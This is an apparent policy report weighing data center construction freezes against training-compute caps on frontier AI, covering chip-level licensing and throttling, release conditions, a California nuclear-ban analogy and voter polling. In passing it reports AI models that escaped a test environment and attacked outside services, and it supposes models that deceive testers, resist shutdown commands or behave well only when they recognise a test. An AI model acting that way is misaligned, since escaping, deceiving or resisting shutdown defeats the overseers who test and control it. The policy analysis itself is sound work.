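Much of the current work aims to prove that chips are running only approved models. Such proof could suit a data center that serves customers and does no training, but it would help less at a company that is allowed to train up to a limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checks on the size of training runs arguably more demanding, but notes that they would let some training continue. A government that wants a cap rather than a complete ban on training should fund research on these checks now.

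### Licenses built into the chips

The layers described so far help a regulator find out about a training run, but a license built into each chip could stop one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and sends it back, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops an essential part of the chip from working. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

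With daily licenses, the regulator could stop the startup's run by refusing to renew them, but it would have to act before the end of the sixth day, when the run would pass 10^24 FLOP. The security circuits can't distinguish an illegal training run from a chatbot, so officials would still need evidence from the cloud bill, an auditor or a witness to know when to refuse.

Slowing a chip may be less disruptive than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) reports that restricting parts of a chip's memory system cut its performance by up to 80%, though only in a simulation of an older Nvidia chip. Petrie's design also exists only on paper. Neither would help with chips already in use, because they lack the necessary circuits.

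Chip licensing would give somebody the power to switch off a large part of the country's computing. Anyone who stole the signing keys could approve any run, and losing the keys could permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve their use. Ordinary courts can order a cloud company to cut off a customer without creating these risks, so a domestic regulator should probably leave chip licenses until last.

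### Why a domestic regulator needs less proof

A treaty inspector in a rival country has to assume that the government may be helping the violators. The government could order employees to stay silent, forge the electricity records and declare a building a military secret. That is why Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and why so much research is about evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, because the technical tools aren't ready. David doesn't claim to be an expert, but the reasoning is plausible.

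A domestic regulator can order a startup suspected of exceeding the cap, along with its cloud company, bank and former employees, to hand over documents and testify under oath. They don't all have the same interests, so anyone considering a lie would have to weigh the risk that another would tell the truth. A suspicious bill is enough to justify a subpoena, and the documents can then prove the violation without a sensor.

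Ansari similarly concludes that cloud records, customer checks and legal licensing, which are among the more mature mechanisms, suit domestic regulation best. Treaty verification depends more on chip meters, proofs of training and off-switches, which still need years of research. Ansari also warns against writing a law that assumes such hardware already exists, because nobody could enforce it.

Domestic enforcement can restrain companies, but it gives other countries little reason to believe that the government itself is obeying the cap. A government that secretly wanted a more powerful model for its military could tell its regulator to ignore the violation.

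### Trade secrets, cost and penalties

A competitor who saw a log of every training job could learn which ideas a company was testing and how big its next model would be. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule, it called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it. The Defense Production Act would have kept the reports confidential, but a database of every frontier developer's plans would also attract foreign spies.

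The safest arrangement is probably to leave the logs at the company, where auditors could read them and send the regulator only the totals and anything suspicious. Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a short list of claims to check and keep model parameters, customer data and training data private. Researchers are still working out how to do this well. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it.

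Companies may accept closer monitoring under a cap than they would from an ordinary regulator, because they also want to know what their competitors are doing. After the employees' letter of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The cost of enforcement would depend largely on how many runs officials had to review. Under the draft agreement, OpenAI alone could submit hundreds of experiments a day for approval, too many for any office to study each one closely. Officials could approve routine experiments in batches, inspect a random sample and concentrate on the runs nearest the limit. The office would still need engineers who could earn far more at the companies they were checking.

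Penalties in current law are mostly too small to enforce a cap. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a tenth to a fifth of what the startup's run cost. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be at least twice what it expects to gain from breaking the cap. A $2 billion fine would therefore deter it only if it expected to gain $1 billion or less, and a lead in AI could be worth far more.

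Fines alone may therefore not be enough. A cap could also make executives personally liable for false declarations, which the prison terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might do, and forbid anyone to use or sell an illegal model. The government has issued similar orders before. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data.

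A court can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so it is much better to stop a startup in its first week than to punish it in its second year. This is the main argument for requiring approval in advance and live reports from cloud companies.

### Will it get harder?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Six more would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to untracked owners.

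As algorithms improve, the startup would need fewer chips to train an equally capable model. At the three-fold yearly gain used earlier, 500 H100s could do it in a month after two years, and 60 could after four years. Even if the government kept lowering the limit, it would then have to watch every customer who rented 60 chips, rather than just those who rented 5,000. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from three-fold to 60-fold a year, and at the upper end the drop from 5,000 chips to 60 would take little more than a year.

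Governments could keep more chips within regulators' reach by tracking sales and requiring new chips to report their location. Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. He wants developers to report their capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with whistleblower protections and perhaps resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. These measures would not stop anyone from training a model today, but they would strengthen the largest cloud companies, and a corrupt government could misuse a registry of everyone's computers.

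Some parts of enforcement should get easier. Illinois's auditors will gain experience from 2028, and prototypes like Amodo's may become products. But chip meters may not be ready before chip manufacturing becomes too widespread to control. Ansari estimates that the meters and similar hardware need six to eight years or more, while manufacturing may reach that point between about 2032 and 2036.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so a government can't use the argument to work out how long it has. But the argument does suggest that a government should start by recording where chips go. Engineers can improve a poor sensor later, and Barnett counts failures of chip monitoring among the reversible problems. If nobody records where this year's chips go, though, a future regulator may never find them all.

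## When would each restriction end, and would AI be safe by then?

No construction freeze proposed so far would have to last until AI is safe. The federal freeze would end when Congress passed laws on AI products, workers and data center sites, and most state and local freezes end on a fixed date or when officials finish a study or a set of rules. Scher and colleagues would keep their training-compute cap until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. That is the right condition for a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but meeting it could take decades, and they leave open how to measure it.

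### The release conditions side by side

These are the main release conditions:

| Restriction | Ends when | Who decides | Must AI be safer by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal freeze | Congress passes laws on AI products, workers and sites, and one of them expressly ends the freeze | Congress and the president | Only if the laws work |
| Freezes with end dates (Montgomery County; the Maine and Vermont bills) | The date arrives | Nobody | No |
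| New York's Executive Order 62 | The state finishes its environmental study | State officials | No |
| Oldham County, Kentucky | The county has new rules for data centers | County officials | No |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated | Yes |
| Pause in the September 2026 bill | A new federal regulator is running, with rules and a way to review models | In effect, the regulator | Not necessarily |
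| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The United States and China | Yes |

State and local officials have set conditions for ending their freezes that reflect their own concerns. New York wants time to write rules that protect the environment and the power grid, according to ABC7's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It could finish those rules without learning anything about how AI models behave. Officials can also drop an end date, as Oldham County did in November 2025 when it made its 150-day freeze indefinite, according to Troutman.

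The federal freeze has the longest list. The U.S. Senate text requires one or more laws to ensure that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that the products are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth;
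- new or upgraded data centers don't raise consumers' power bills, don't worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

One of these laws must also expressly end the freeze. If Congress passed everything else and left that sentence out, the freeze would continue.

The construction freeze would end once the listed laws passed, whether or not they worked. Construction could resume the day after the president signed them, before federal officials had reviewed any AI products. Read strictly, parts of the list are impossible to satisfy, since no law can ensure that AI never displaces a worker, but Congress would decide when the freeze ended. A later Congress could also repeal the freeze without passing any of the listed laws, because no Congress can bind the next. The list mostly shows what the sponsors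 would demand in return for letting construction resume.

Although the bill's findings quote the 2025 statement, its release conditions require neither scientific consensus nor strong public support.

### Clean power and dangerous models

The conditions on sites and the safety of AI can come apart in either direction:

| | AI judged safe | AI judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Site conditions met** | A town approves a solar-powered data center that pays for its own power lines, and researchers can show that the models trained there stay under human control. The freeze ends at the right time. | The same data center trains a model that deceives its testers. Federal officials won't let the company sell it, but the company uses it for its own research. The freeze has ended too early. |
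| **Site conditions unmet** | Researchers learn how to control advanced AI, but Congress is deadlocked over union labor. Nobody can build a data center to run the safe models for hospitals. The freeze lasts too long. | Gas turbines pollute a neighborhood, and nobody can explain why the newest model lies. The freeze continues, as it should, though developers can still train on the chips they have. |

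The top right case is the most worrying. Suppose environmental groups win everything they ask for, so every new data center runs on clean power and its owner pays for the grid upgrades it needs. Their complaint would be settled, but the risk from training would be no lower, and it might be higher because the new buildings would hold more chips.

The bottom left case would hurt people differently, because a two-year dispute over construction wages would delay any medical advances that safe AI could speed up. The bill's sponsors might answer that workers deserve those wages whether or not AI is dangerous, and that now is when they have some bargaining power. That is a reasonable argument for a labor policy, but it has nothing to do with whether a pause is still necessary.

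The bill's safety condition doesn't prevent the top right case, because it covers products "before those products are released". A model that a company trains and uses only internally may never become a product. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services in July 2026 were unreleased, so a law that met the bill's condition might not have applied to them. Congress could write a broader law, and the bill's phrase about the future of humanity would give it a good reason to, but a narrow law would be enough to end the freeze.

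The September bill is better on this point. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new regulator would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. A training-compute cap also applies before a model exists, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

### Conditions that concern AI itself

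The 2025 statement comes closest to what most safety researchers want, but someone would have to devise a procedure for deciding when there is "broad scientific consensus." One option is to survey researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A law could keep the ban until fewer than, say, 5% of respondents saw that much risk. But researchers could answer strategically to end or prolong the ban, and many of them work for companies that would profit if it ended.

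The pause in the September bill would probably be much shorter. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later, and its main rule on mortgages took effect in January 2014. If an AI regulator kept to the same schedule, the pause would last one to three and a half years, depending on which rules had to be ready. A president could shorten the pause by appointing a director quickly and accepting minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the agency understaffed. The regulator would keep reviewing models after the pause ended, and the ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

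Scher and colleagues ask for much more. Their conditions for lifting the limits may include:

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), with years of success at solving its problems;
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a single AI development project under worldwide monitoring, which would proceed cautiously.

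World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. In their view, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, so they would prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. One reply is that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and people would have to trust those systems, or at least control them, before relying on their answers. The think tank IFP reported that AI agents have since outperformed human researchers on one open safety problem. That makes the objection stronger than it was in 2025, though problems are easiest to automate when anyone can score the answer.

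Another difficulty with the first two conditions is harder to resolve. Scher and colleagues expect the worst alignment problems to appear only in systems far more capable than today's, which nobody could train under the cap. Researchers could spend ten years showing that their methods work on models below 10^24 FLOP and still not know whether they would work at 10^27. The monitored project could test the methods on gradually stronger models, which seems to be the solution, but the limits would have to loosen for that project before anyone had finished proving that loosening them was safe.

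The United States and China would also both have to agree to any loosening or lasting reduction of the limits. If they disagreed, the limits would stay the same, and better algorithms would allow more capable models each year unless the draft's restrictions on research had stopped that improvement.

The pause could also end because it was failing. If leaders believed a rival was secretly building superintelligence, they might abandon the agreement and build their own. In that case, AI would be no safer than when they signed.

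### California's fifty-year wait

California has already restricted a dangerous technology without setting an end date. In 1976, its legislature barred new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission found that a federal agency had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) upheld the law because, although nuclear safety was a federal matter, states could make economic decisions about power plants, and a plant's cost depended on what would happen to its waste.

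The Energy Commission has never made the finding, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications of a bill to study new reactors. The federal government was due to start taking spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but technical, legal and management problems have left the country without one. The Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025) notes that the ban exempted plants that already had approval. One of them, Diablo Canyon, opened in the mid-1980s and still produces more than 8% of the state's electricity.

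The condition prevented construction for half a century. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) praises it for requiring the industry to deal with its waste before building more plants. But neither the industry nor the federal government dealt with the waste. California could only wait for the federal government to act, and the state's ban gave it little reason to act quickly.

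California is now reconsidering its nuclear ban because legislators worry less than they used to about storing spent fuel and more about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045, Ivan Penn reports in the New York Times' *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026). In February 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon filed a bill that could have exempted newer reactor designs and effectively ended the ban, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). Construction unions supported the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). By May, legislators had reduced the bill to a study. The governor signed it on September 30. The commission has until January 2028 to finish the study and recommend changes to the two sections of law that contain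 the ban, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

California's ban on new reactors may well end before anyone has solved the problem that justified it. Congress could likewise end an AI freeze because the country wanted more computing, and not because anyone had made AI safe. The freeze would probably end sooner than the ban, because AI companies want far more data centers than they have. California's ban blocked little that anyone was trying to build, since utilities across the country ordered few reactors after the late 1970s.

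### Settling the argument about electricity bills

Legislators can also settle complaints one at a time. On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need. Its supporters called it a "modest first start", according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers on energy costs* (2026).

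The House bill is modest even on electricity. Congress can't force state regulators to follow such a standard when they set rates (Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" rules that states were already adopting, and they thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The bill partly addresses only one of the seven things that Sanders's freeze would require laws to ensure.

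It also has no provisions on AI safety, although some House Republicans pointed to it when reporters asked what they planned to do about the subject. That week, Congress did not expect to vote on AI regulation soon, according to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026).

Making data centers cover their own costs is good policy whether or not anyone pauses AI. But each complaint that legislators settle removes a reason for a freeze, and the easiest complaints to settle have the least to do with safety. Local consent is an example. The findings in Sanders's bill describe Meta's enormous data center in Louisiana as a warning. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who represents part of the state, boasted during the debate that taxes from the project had paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers. Residents who received that much money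 might happily approve another data center.

### The rush after release

A restriction that ends suddenly may cause a burst of the activity it held back, because during a freeze with a known end date, companies can buy land, finish their designs and prepare applications to file as soon as it ends. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects in the state were waiting to connect to the grid at the time. Some of these projects aren't data centers, and developers will never build many of the others. But if they were all AI data centers, they could hold about 8 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, or half of all the AI computing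 that was running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Chips could also pile up during a construction freeze. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62% of the chips at the end of that year are new. If manufacturers kept making that many each year during a two-year freeze and owners stored them all, the stored chips would come to 1.2 times the installed stock, and the world's computing power could slightly more than double as buildings opened. This is close to a worst case. Buyers would probably order fewer chips, because chips lose value as better ones appear and Troutman already advises builders to plan for the cost of storing equipment. New buildings also take a year or more to build, though contractors could finish the half-built ones sooner.

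A training-compute cap could cause a sharper jump. Suppose it lasts two years and doesn't limit chips or research. The stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. When the cap ends, a developer that uses the same share of the world's chips for the same number of days can complete a run equivalent to:

**2.6² × 3² = 61 times its largest run before the cap**

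Once a training-compute cap ended, a developer could start a much larger training run without waiting for construction, because the chips would already be running. The developer would also skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while they were still small. A construction freeze avoids this particular danger because developers can apply better algorithms to full-sized training runs while it lasts. Scher and colleagues would reduce the jump by restricting research and perhaps limiting chip production, but those are among the most intrusive parts of their plan.

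Governments could also lift a cap in steps. If each step tripled the limit, it would take eight steps to go from 10^24 FLOP to 4 × 10^27, the size of the largest training runs in December 2026 according to the long-run trend. With six months of testing after each step, the process would take four years. Officials could stop at any point, and a model that misbehaved would be only somewhat more capable than one they had already studied.

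### Dates, findings and measurements

An end date is the easiest condition to write and to obey. Nobody has to judge whether it has been met, companies can plan around it, and legislators have to vote again if they want to extend the restriction. It suits New York's questions about water and the grid, which a year or two of work might answer. It is a poor way to end a pause on dangerous AI, because nobody can schedule the scientific discoveries needed to make AI safe, and a company that dislikes the pause only has to wait for it to expire.

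A regulator making a finding can consider evidence that legislators did not foresee. But the regulator may give in to industry pressure or never make the finding, as in California. If officials do nothing, a restriction with an end date expires, while one that can be lifted only after a finding stays in force, which is the safer default if the danger is real.

Measured risk thresholds are harder to interpret loosely. For example, a law could keep a cap until the strongest permitted models had gone through 10,000 independent trials without once resisting a shutdown command. Zero failures in 10,000 trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate was below about 0.03%. Across a million agents that each received one such command a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures daily. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognized a test might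 behave well only during the test.

Safety tests are more useful for keeping a restriction in place than for ending it. If a model resists shutdown in a test, officials have a clear reason to wait, but passing the test only removes that reason and doesn't show that the model is safe. The best condition for ending a pause would probably require a regulator to find that AI is safe, forbid that finding while any agreed test was failing, and set an annual deadline for publishing a decision. California's law restricting new nuclear plants had no such deadline, so its Energy Commission could leave the question open for fifty years.

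## Which one do voters understand and support?

Voters understand a construction freeze better than a training-compute cap, and in November 2026 they approved local restrictions on data centers almost everywhere they voted on them. Most Americans also want AI development to slow down, but there appears to be no good public poll on limiting training compute. Support for a freeze doesn't necessarily mean support for a cap, because most people who oppose data centers give reasons that have little to do with AI itself.

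### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won one. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes the main kinds:

| What voters did | Where |
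|---|---|
| Banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio |
| Banned data centers of any size | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio; one community each in California and Florida |
| Backed a freeze or other limits, or advised officials against data centers | Illinois (seven measures) and New Jersey (one) |
| Refused to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley | Nevada |
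| Required a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million | One community in Wisconsin |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

These communities weren't typical of the country. Citizens put some of the questions on the ballot and local governments put others there, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Neither is likely to do that where nobody is worried. But the result is too lopsided to dismiss, and a habit of voting no can't fully explain it, because opponents of data centers had to vote yes to pass a ban in Ohio and no to keep them out of the Eldorado Valley.

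The measures would do little to slow frontier training. A site just under the 25-megawatt limit in Conneaut could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap, in less than two days. The votes also can't show whether people would support a cap. Towns control what companies build on their land but not how companies train models, so no town could have put a cap on its ballot.

### Candidates who ran on a freeze

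In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa built her campaign for governor around an immediate freeze on data center construction and beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott. In New Hampshire, Republican Gov. Kelly Ayotte said in September that she would seek a freeze, and she won reelection. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) presents both races as part of a popular revolt. David Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

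Neither result shows how many votes the issue moved. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Democrats swept Texas that night, so Hinojosa may have won partly because it was a good year for the party. Abbott had also frozen several pending projects until they passed an audit, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, so Texans weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the industry. Ayotte was a sitting governor, and sitting governors usually win.

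In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Sen. Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Brown also won. At the least, these races suggest that candidates of either party can oppose data centers and still win.

Some politicians now want both kinds of restriction. In early December, Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

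### A year of changing minds about data centers

Opposition to local data centers has grown. In a November 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 people, about 40% supported data centers in their area and 32% opposed them, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In an August 2026 Heatmap Pro survey of 2,045 registered voters, three-quarters said they would oppose one near their home, and more than 60% would oppose it strongly, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The two polls used different questions, so the real change may be smaller, but Heatmap's own series moved 33 points toward opposition in a year.

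In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people, 11% supported building an AI data center where they live and 65% opposed it (UMass Poll, *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

Opposing a nearby data center isn't the same as supporting a freeze, however. Someone who doesn't want one across the road may be quite happy for a company to build it in Nevada. Polls about freezes give mixed results:

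- **A temporary ban in Ohio:** 71% of Ohioans were in favor in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, Trapnell reports.
- **A national freeze or clear rules:** in July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters which they would prefer. Only 23% chose "a moratorium halting the construction of all new data centers," while 57% chose rules on transparency, community input and bills, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026).
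- **Statewide freezes:** support softened when companies promised to pay for the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage, as Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported in October.

Many people seem to support a freeze as a way to get better terms. Fewer of them want to stop construction if they can get those terms directly.

### Do voters want to pause AI?

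Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults held this view, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

Whether voters want a pause depends heavily on the choices a pollster gives them. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 25% opposed it and 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans.

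Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options instead of two. 30% of adults thought American companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," while 47% preferred to slow development down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. So a majority will accept a pause when the only other choice is to reject it, but many of them would prefer something milder.

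Krueger cites September polls by the Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum favor a pause, but gives no figures from either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so. Someone can see that risk and still think a pause would be useless or that China would ignore it.

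The October poll in CNBC's report shows a wider party gap. Krueger reports that 70% of Democrats wanted companies to pause advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement preferred that companies keep going, by nearly 55% to 27%, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict the 63% in the Data for Progress poll, because MAGA supporters aren't all Republicans, but that figure would probably be lower if more polls mentioned the option of carrying on while Congress acts.

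### The missing question about compute

Data for Progress came closest to asking voters about a training-compute cap. The bill's pause would work much like a cap, but Common Dreams mentions no FLOP threshold in its report on the poll question. The result suggests that a politician could vote for a cap, call it a pause on advanced AI and expect most voters to approve. It doesn't show what voters would think of the cap's details, such as whether they would prefer a threshold of 10^24 FLOP or 10^27.

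Voters may also expect more from a cap than it can deliver. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Someone who wants that limit on what AI can do might be disappointed by a fixed FLOP cap, because better algorithms would allow more capable models under it every year. The same person might find a cap of 10^24 FLOP too strict, because it would forbid new training runs on the scale of models that people already use without much worry.

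Answers to a poll question about FLOP would be hard to interpret. Hardly anyone has an opinion on training computation, so the pollster would have to explain it first, and most people would then be reacting to the explanation. For example, calling the policy "a limit on the size of the most powerful AI systems" makes it sound prudent, while calling it "a federal limit on computing" makes it sound as if it would restrict people's laptops.

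### What happens when voters get a third choice?

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, tested how support for a ban on AI and a ban on data centers changed depending on the alternative offered. People chose between each ban and no AI rules, and between each ban and allowing the same activity with safety rules. The AI ban covered systems more powerful than today's and would last until research proved them safe.

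| Restriction | Ban or no AI rules? | Ban or safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| No data centers in the local area | Ban wins, 57% to 21% | Ban loses, 38% to 47% |
| No AI more powerful than today's, for now | Ban wins, 63% to 17% | Ban loses, 21% to 66% |

The data center ban kept two-thirds of its support when people could choose safety rules, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third. This is the best evidence available that a freeze has firmer support than a pause on AI, but it comes from one survey of a volunteer online panel and compares a local ban with a general one.

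The choice also assumes that the safety rules in the question could stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Anybody who believed this would sensibly choose the rules over a ban. Researchers who want a pause mostly doubt that anyone yet knows how to write such rules, so the 66% may reflect voters' trust in regulation more than how much risk they would accept.

### A building has neighbors

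Ordinary people can see what a construction freeze restricts and judge how it would affect them more easily than they can with a compute cap. A data center goes through a planning hearing and has an electricity bill, and its neighbors can hear its fans, photograph its turbines and complain to a council member they know. A training run of 10^24 FLOP might happen in a rented hall three states away, and even the people who live next to that hall wouldn't know when it began or ended.

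The effects people can see in their own neighborhoods also seem to shape their opinions more than their electricity bills do. In the YouGov poll of November 2025, worries about the community's quality of life explained support for data centers twice as well as electricity prices did, although about two-thirds of people expected prices to rise. In a September poll reported in *Vast majority of Americans oppose data centers while using AI* (Rowe, 2026), data centers were the least popular of five kinds of large development.

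Buildings also give people with broader worries something to oppose. Brookings describes data centers as the physical form of the companies that lead AI, and notes that some residents also worry about jobs or Big Tech's power. Someone who fears superintelligence can attend a hearing on a rezoning, but there are no such hearings on training runs.

Voters can support a limit without understanding its technical unit. Voters in four Ohio towns approved a limit of 25 megawatts, and though most of them probably couldn't have said how much computing that allows, they knew it meant no big data centers. Drivers accept a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% in the same way, because they understand drunk driving even if they don't understand the chemistry. A campaign for a training-compute cap would need to describe what the cap prevents in similarly familiar terms, and "AI smarter than its makers can control"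 might work.

A cap would also have some political advantages. It would restrict a few AI companies, and 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the heads of such companies. It would not affect existing chatbots, which matters because 69% of the people in Rowe's report use AI. When voting on a building, few of those users would think about how a long freeze might affect prices.

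The visible results of a construction freeze can also mislead people. When a council blocks a data center, residents can see that they have won, but the developer may train the same model elsewhere. A compute cap could prevent a dangerous model without the public seeing any result.

### Krueger's reading of the midterms

Krueger argues that voters "want a pause on AI development itself," and that their objections went beyond power bills and nearby server farms. The polls partly support this, since most people would slow AI down and many would pause it. But the local votes are poor evidence for the claim, because most opponents of data centers give other reasons.

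The UMass pollsters asked people to explain their views on data centers in their own words, then used AI to sort the answers. Environmental or resource concerns came up in 28% of answers, land use and local disruption in 15%, general distrust of AI or its companies in 13%, and bills and other costs in 10%. Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the poll, concluded that opposition to data centers shouldn't be read as a stand-in for broader fears about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs, local control and land use as voters' concerns.

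The timing also suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition to local data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose 12 points in four months, to 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%.

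MAGA supporters are perhaps the clearest example of a group that supports AI development but opposes data centers nearby. In the October poll, by about two to one, they wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but they opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home by 40% to 29%.

Krueger's case isn't hopeless, though. Annenberg finished its survey in July, before many of the year's warnings about rogue AI agents. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that AI's own favorability dropped sharply between December 2025 and September. People asked for a reason may also mention water first because it is easier to explain than superintelligence, even if both worry them.

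The AI Policy Institute's results also support Krueger's argument. Its safety rules for data centers covered extreme risks, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not water, noise or bills. Support for the local ban still fell by 19 points. Those voters seem to have cared about what the computers would do, although they may have thought of AI rules only because the question mentioned them.

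Krueger is probably right that unease about AI adds to hostility toward data centers, but wrong to treat votes against data centers as support for a pause.

### Would support survive a price tag?

Support for pausing AI may rest on the same general unease and weaken once people hear the downsides of a pause. Few of the popular questions mention a real downside. Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," but people who already think AI is moving too fast would count a slowdown as a benefit. A harder question would mention delayed medical research, losses in retirement accounts that hold technology shares, or the chance that China would take the lead.

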